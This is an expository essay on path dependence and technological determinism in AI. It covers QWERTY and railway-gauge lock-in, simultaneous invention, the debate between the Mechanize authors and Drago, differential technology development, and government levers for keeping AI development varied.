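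The most famous dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard, which its designer arranged partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued that it became standard because typing schools taught it first, and that it kept out the faster Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. Puffert prefers an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that it is about 10% less efficient. They disagree about whether QWERTY was a poor choice, but nobody disputes that most typists ended up using it.

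Many customers can switch to a rival's model with modest effort, so they do not seem to be locked in to one AI company. Lock-in to the transformer is more plausible, because chips, software and engineers' skills have developed around it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in. If chip makers expect the transformer to stay dominant, they will design chips for it, which gives developers another reason to use it. Still, a company with a promising alternative could sell it at a loss at first, as in the example with B.

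Lock-in can also produce variety between regions. By the 1870s, North American railways had six widely used gauges, because regions had started with different gauges and new lines copied their neighbours. Australia and Argentina still have three each. The same could happen in AI if export controls or incompatible laws separated countries' markets. Chinese developers might then settle on one design and American developers on another.

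A government can cause lock-in too. Most nuclear power stations use a reactor design that was developed for submarines. The economist Robin Cowan argued that the United States rushed this design into use during the Cold War to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology, and that other designs might have turned out better if they had been developed as much.

### Is the future of AI already written?

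In Arthur's model, the winner depends on chance. Strong technological determinism holds that chance and choice hardly matter, because physics and economic incentives determine what people will invent. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies this view to AI, arguing that AI will replace human labour throughout the economy and that people can only speed this up or slow it down.

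Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Barnett also devised the trillion-dollar example.

Barnett and his co-authors draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and cities with street grids. Barnett and his co-authors also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained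 it.

*Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, gives more systematic evidence. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 discoveries and inventions and counted how many people had independently made each one. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern one expects when many people each have a small chance of success. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62% said that someone else had anticipated their work at least once.

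This is good evidence that individual inventors are often replaceable, but weaker evidence that every possible invention soon appears. If the number of inventors per possible invention follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, about 37% of possible inventions have no inventor during the period. Historians cannot easily list inventions that nobody made, so any collection of real cases makes invention look more inevitable than it was.

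Kelly also distinguishes a general idea from its particular form. Before Thomas Edison, 23 people had invented electric light bulbs, with different filaments, shapes and voltages. During the Second World War, six isolated teams found the same basic formula for a nuclear chain reaction, but only two used it in their experiments. The formula may have been inevitable once physicists knew enough, but how each country used it was not.

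Large language models may have been nearly inevitable once there was enough text and computing power. Simultaneous invention is little help in judging the claim that companies will use them to replace workers rather than assist them, because that claim is about how the models are used, not whether they are invented.

### Will full automation displace assistive tools?

Barnett and his co-authors make a separate economic argument for full automation. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but if a robot can clean a room alone, a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Tools that assist people are limited by the number of people and their time, so companies that remove the people should eventually outcompete those that don't.

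This argument is strong where human work is the bottleneck, as in software. A company that could automate reviewing and releasing code as well as writing it would no longer have that bottleneck.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson reply that an automatic system has to be almost flawless, whereas an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes. If a job has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the job without an error only 36% of the time, so a person who can spot and correct the errors is very valuable. At 99.9% per step, the AI finishes 98% of jobs without an error, and paying someone to watch every step makes much less sense.

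The economists' argument therefore depends on how reliable AI becomes. In February 2026 they thought AI that could replace all human expertise was far off. Since then, general models' results in mathematics have weakened the argument as it applies to work that a computer can check. It remains stronger for work such as nursing, where mistakes can be hard to notice and impossible to undo.

### Wheels, solar panels and the end of empires

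Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply to the determinists. The title compares determinism with John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person.

One of Drago's historical examples is the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no carts, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of having them pull wagons. Some historians say Mexico had no carts because it lacked suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. A determinist can answer that wheels are common in Mexico City today. But if a useful technology can arrive centuries late, many generations live without it, and the prediction that technologies appear in "roughly the same order" is very loose.

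Determinists cite cases where governments failed to control a technology. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American limits on strong encryption collapsed within about five years. Barnett and his co-authors accept that countries have restricted nuclear energy, but they say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them.

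Drago answers with the example of renewable energy. Solar power was once too expensive to compete, and governments subsidised it until it could. If substitutes make a technology easier to control, people can gain some control by developing a substitute early. This is probably the best reply to the determinists, because Drago accepts their rule about substitutes and uses it to argue against their conclusion. But the example does not show that a good substitute for full automation exists. Solar panels and coal both produce electricity, while an AI assistant that needs a human worker may never be as cheap as a system that does not.

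He also complains that the determinists' rule cannot be disproved. They say that people cannot give up a technology with a large and rapid advantage. When people do give one up, as with human cloning, the determinists say that its advantage came too slowly. They could make the claim testable by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as they have done for AI. They will have been wrong if full automation becomes cheap and many rich countries still decline to use it.

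How a change happens may matter more than where it ends. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger who largely accepts technological determinism compares how countries left the British Empire. The empire was probably bound to end, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died when India became independent. A society that automates most work over fifty years, with time to change its taxes and schools, could likewise be very different from one that does it in five.

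### The case for deliberate variety

*Diversity and Technological Progress*, a paper by Daron Acemoglu, explains why markets can also produce less variety than would be good for society. Kortum's *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* illustrates the idea with electric cars. Someone who invented a better battery before many people wanted electric cars would earn little at first. By the time demand grew, another inventor would probably have made an even better one. The early battery might have been a valuable step towards the later one, but its inventor would not have shared in the profit. Investors therefore prefer to fund improvements in products that people already buy.

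In AI, this gives companies a reason to improve transformers instead of working on designs that may be valuable in ten years. Acemoglu (2023) estimated in *Distorted Innovation* that similar distortions in automation, health care and energy could be large, although the estimate depends on rough figures for the harms and benefits to others.

Managers' incentives can push in the same direction. Acemoglu and his two co-authors suggest that a firm may automate skilled workers' jobs partly to weaken their bargaining power, even if total output falls. Suppose a firm and its workers produce $100 million and the workers receive $60 million of it. If automation cut output to $90 million and wages to $40 million, the owners' share would rise from $40 million to $50 million before the cost of the machines.

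Other critics think the field's main goal is one cause of uniformity. OpenAI and several other companies aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that this goal puts huge resources under the control of a few engineers. Microsoft had invested $1 billion through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150, to develop GPT-3. That is almost $7 million per employee, which the paper compared to the sums directed by Soviet planners.

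A market without a government plan can still contain a lot of private planning. Siddarth and her co-authors wanted funders to support many approaches that help people work together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online public consultations. In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They argued that people disagree about what the term means and that the field would do better with several specific goals.

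The 2021 argument was partly that pursuing general AI is unproductive and that intelligence is not a single quality that applies equally to every problem. Those claims have held up badly, because models have since become good at many kinds of work, and models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The worry about control has held up better, since only a handful of companies supply the best models. The success of general models may even have made this problem worse, because the more one approach achieves, the harder it is to raise money for another.

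### Helping safer technologies arrive first

Differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up technologies that reduce risks and slowing down those that create them. It does not require stopping any technology forever. If vaccines against a new kind of disease are ready a year before the tools to make that disease, the order alone could save many lives.

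Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes. His argument holds only if the two abilities can be developed separately. Repairing software and attacking it both require finding its flaws, so training like GLM-5.3's can help with both.

Suppose each unit of research raises defensive ability by 10 points, and some fraction of that gain spills over to attackers. The less separable the two uses are, the larger that fraction is, and the more research it takes to put defence 10 points further ahead.

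| Share of the gain that spills over | Research needed | Gain in defence | Gain in attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 units | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 2 units | 20 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 10 units | 100 points | 90 points |

The project costs eight times as much with a 90% spillover as with a 20% spillover, and attackers become far more capable during it. If the spillover were complete, no amount of research would help.

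Filtering the training data to keep a model from learning dangerous material worked much better for biological weapons, at least in small models, than for hacking. Holding back some of a general model's capabilities while advancing others is therefore most promising when the ones held back depend on rare, specialised knowledge.

When abilities cannot be separated, developers can still give software companies early access to a new model, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. This head start ends once the developer publishes the weights. Governments can also pay for defences outside the model, such as vaccines, better ventilation or safer programming languages, which do not make AI any better at attacking.

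Drago wants AI developers to build more powerful specialised systems, such as "AlphaFold for everything". His plan seems realistic for protein research and other fields where specialised systems already lead. It is harder to apply to law or programming, because a narrow system would have to compete with general models that keep improving.

### Coordination without a central plan

Central coordination here means that someone decides which kinds of AI get built. It is one way for a government to influence AI, and the others leave more of the choice to companies.

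| Method | What the government decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Central plan | Goals for the whole country, and perhaps which systems to build | China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 |
| Common rules | What every developer must do or avoid | The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for general-purpose models |
| Procurement | What the government will buy | An American order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and neutrality |
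| Subsidies | Which work gets public money | The American government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024 |
| Export controls | Who abroad may buy a technology | The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 |

China's plan sets targets for adoption but leaves companies to develop competing models, so even this example is only partly a central plan.

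Shared rules can reduce or increase variety. A required safety test that costs $10 million is a small expense for a large company but could ruin a new one. But a rule that let customers move their data easily between AI products would make it less risky to try an unusual one.

A public buyer can be large enough to create a market alone. In 2023, American government insurance programmes paid for about 43% of the country's health spending, or $2.1 trillion. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that these programmes could pay for care by nurses who use AI to do more advanced work. Companies would then have a reason to develop tools for nurses, and the government would not have to choose the model. For AI research, the three economists favour contests in which many teams compete for a prize, partly because a government that funds one team may pick the wrong one.

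Subsidies work best before lock-in. In Arthur's model, once A leads by 30 adopters, even B's natural supporters value A at 1 more than B, so a subsidy for B of less than 1 changes nothing. A subsidy between 1 and 5 brings B's supporters back, at least for a while, and one above 5 makes everyone choose B. By the time A leads by 100, these thresholds have risen to 8 and 12. A government that wanted to keep both technologies would have to act early, before it knew which was better, and choose an amount within a limited range.

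AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) objects that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions and are too unpredictable for this kind of steering. But governments have changed how quickly people adopt a technology. In 2009, about 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records. Congress then introduced payments for adopting them and penalties for failing to, and within a decade nearly all hospitals had them. Congress knew which product it wanted, however, and it is much harder to reward companies for inventing tools that will turn out to help workers.

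### When to expect variety

Whether paths diverge depends largely on whether progress in one field carries over to others and on how strong competitive pressure is. Pressure is strong when a developer or user who chooses differently from rivals soon loses money, customers or military power. It is weaker for a public hospital or a university laboratory, which can keep an unusual system for years.

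Progress in the leading general models carries over from one use to another, and their developers face strong pressure, so these developers are likely to take similar paths. The organisations that use the models often face less pressure. For example, two school systems could buy the same model, and one could use it to replace teachers while the other used it to help them plan lessons. Weather forecasting is more modular, and public weather services can keep more than one kind of system running.

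| | Strong competitive pressure | Weak competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared progress** | A few similar general models, which most users adopt in similar ways. Differences between countries come mainly from laws and public spending. | A few similar general models, but very different uses. Schools, hospitals and governments can produce different outcomes with the same technology. |
| **Modular progress** | Each field settles on its own standard, as railways did in each region. Fields differ from one another, but there is little variety within each. | Several designs survive in the same field. This gives the most variety, but also more duplicated work and more systems that do not fit together. |
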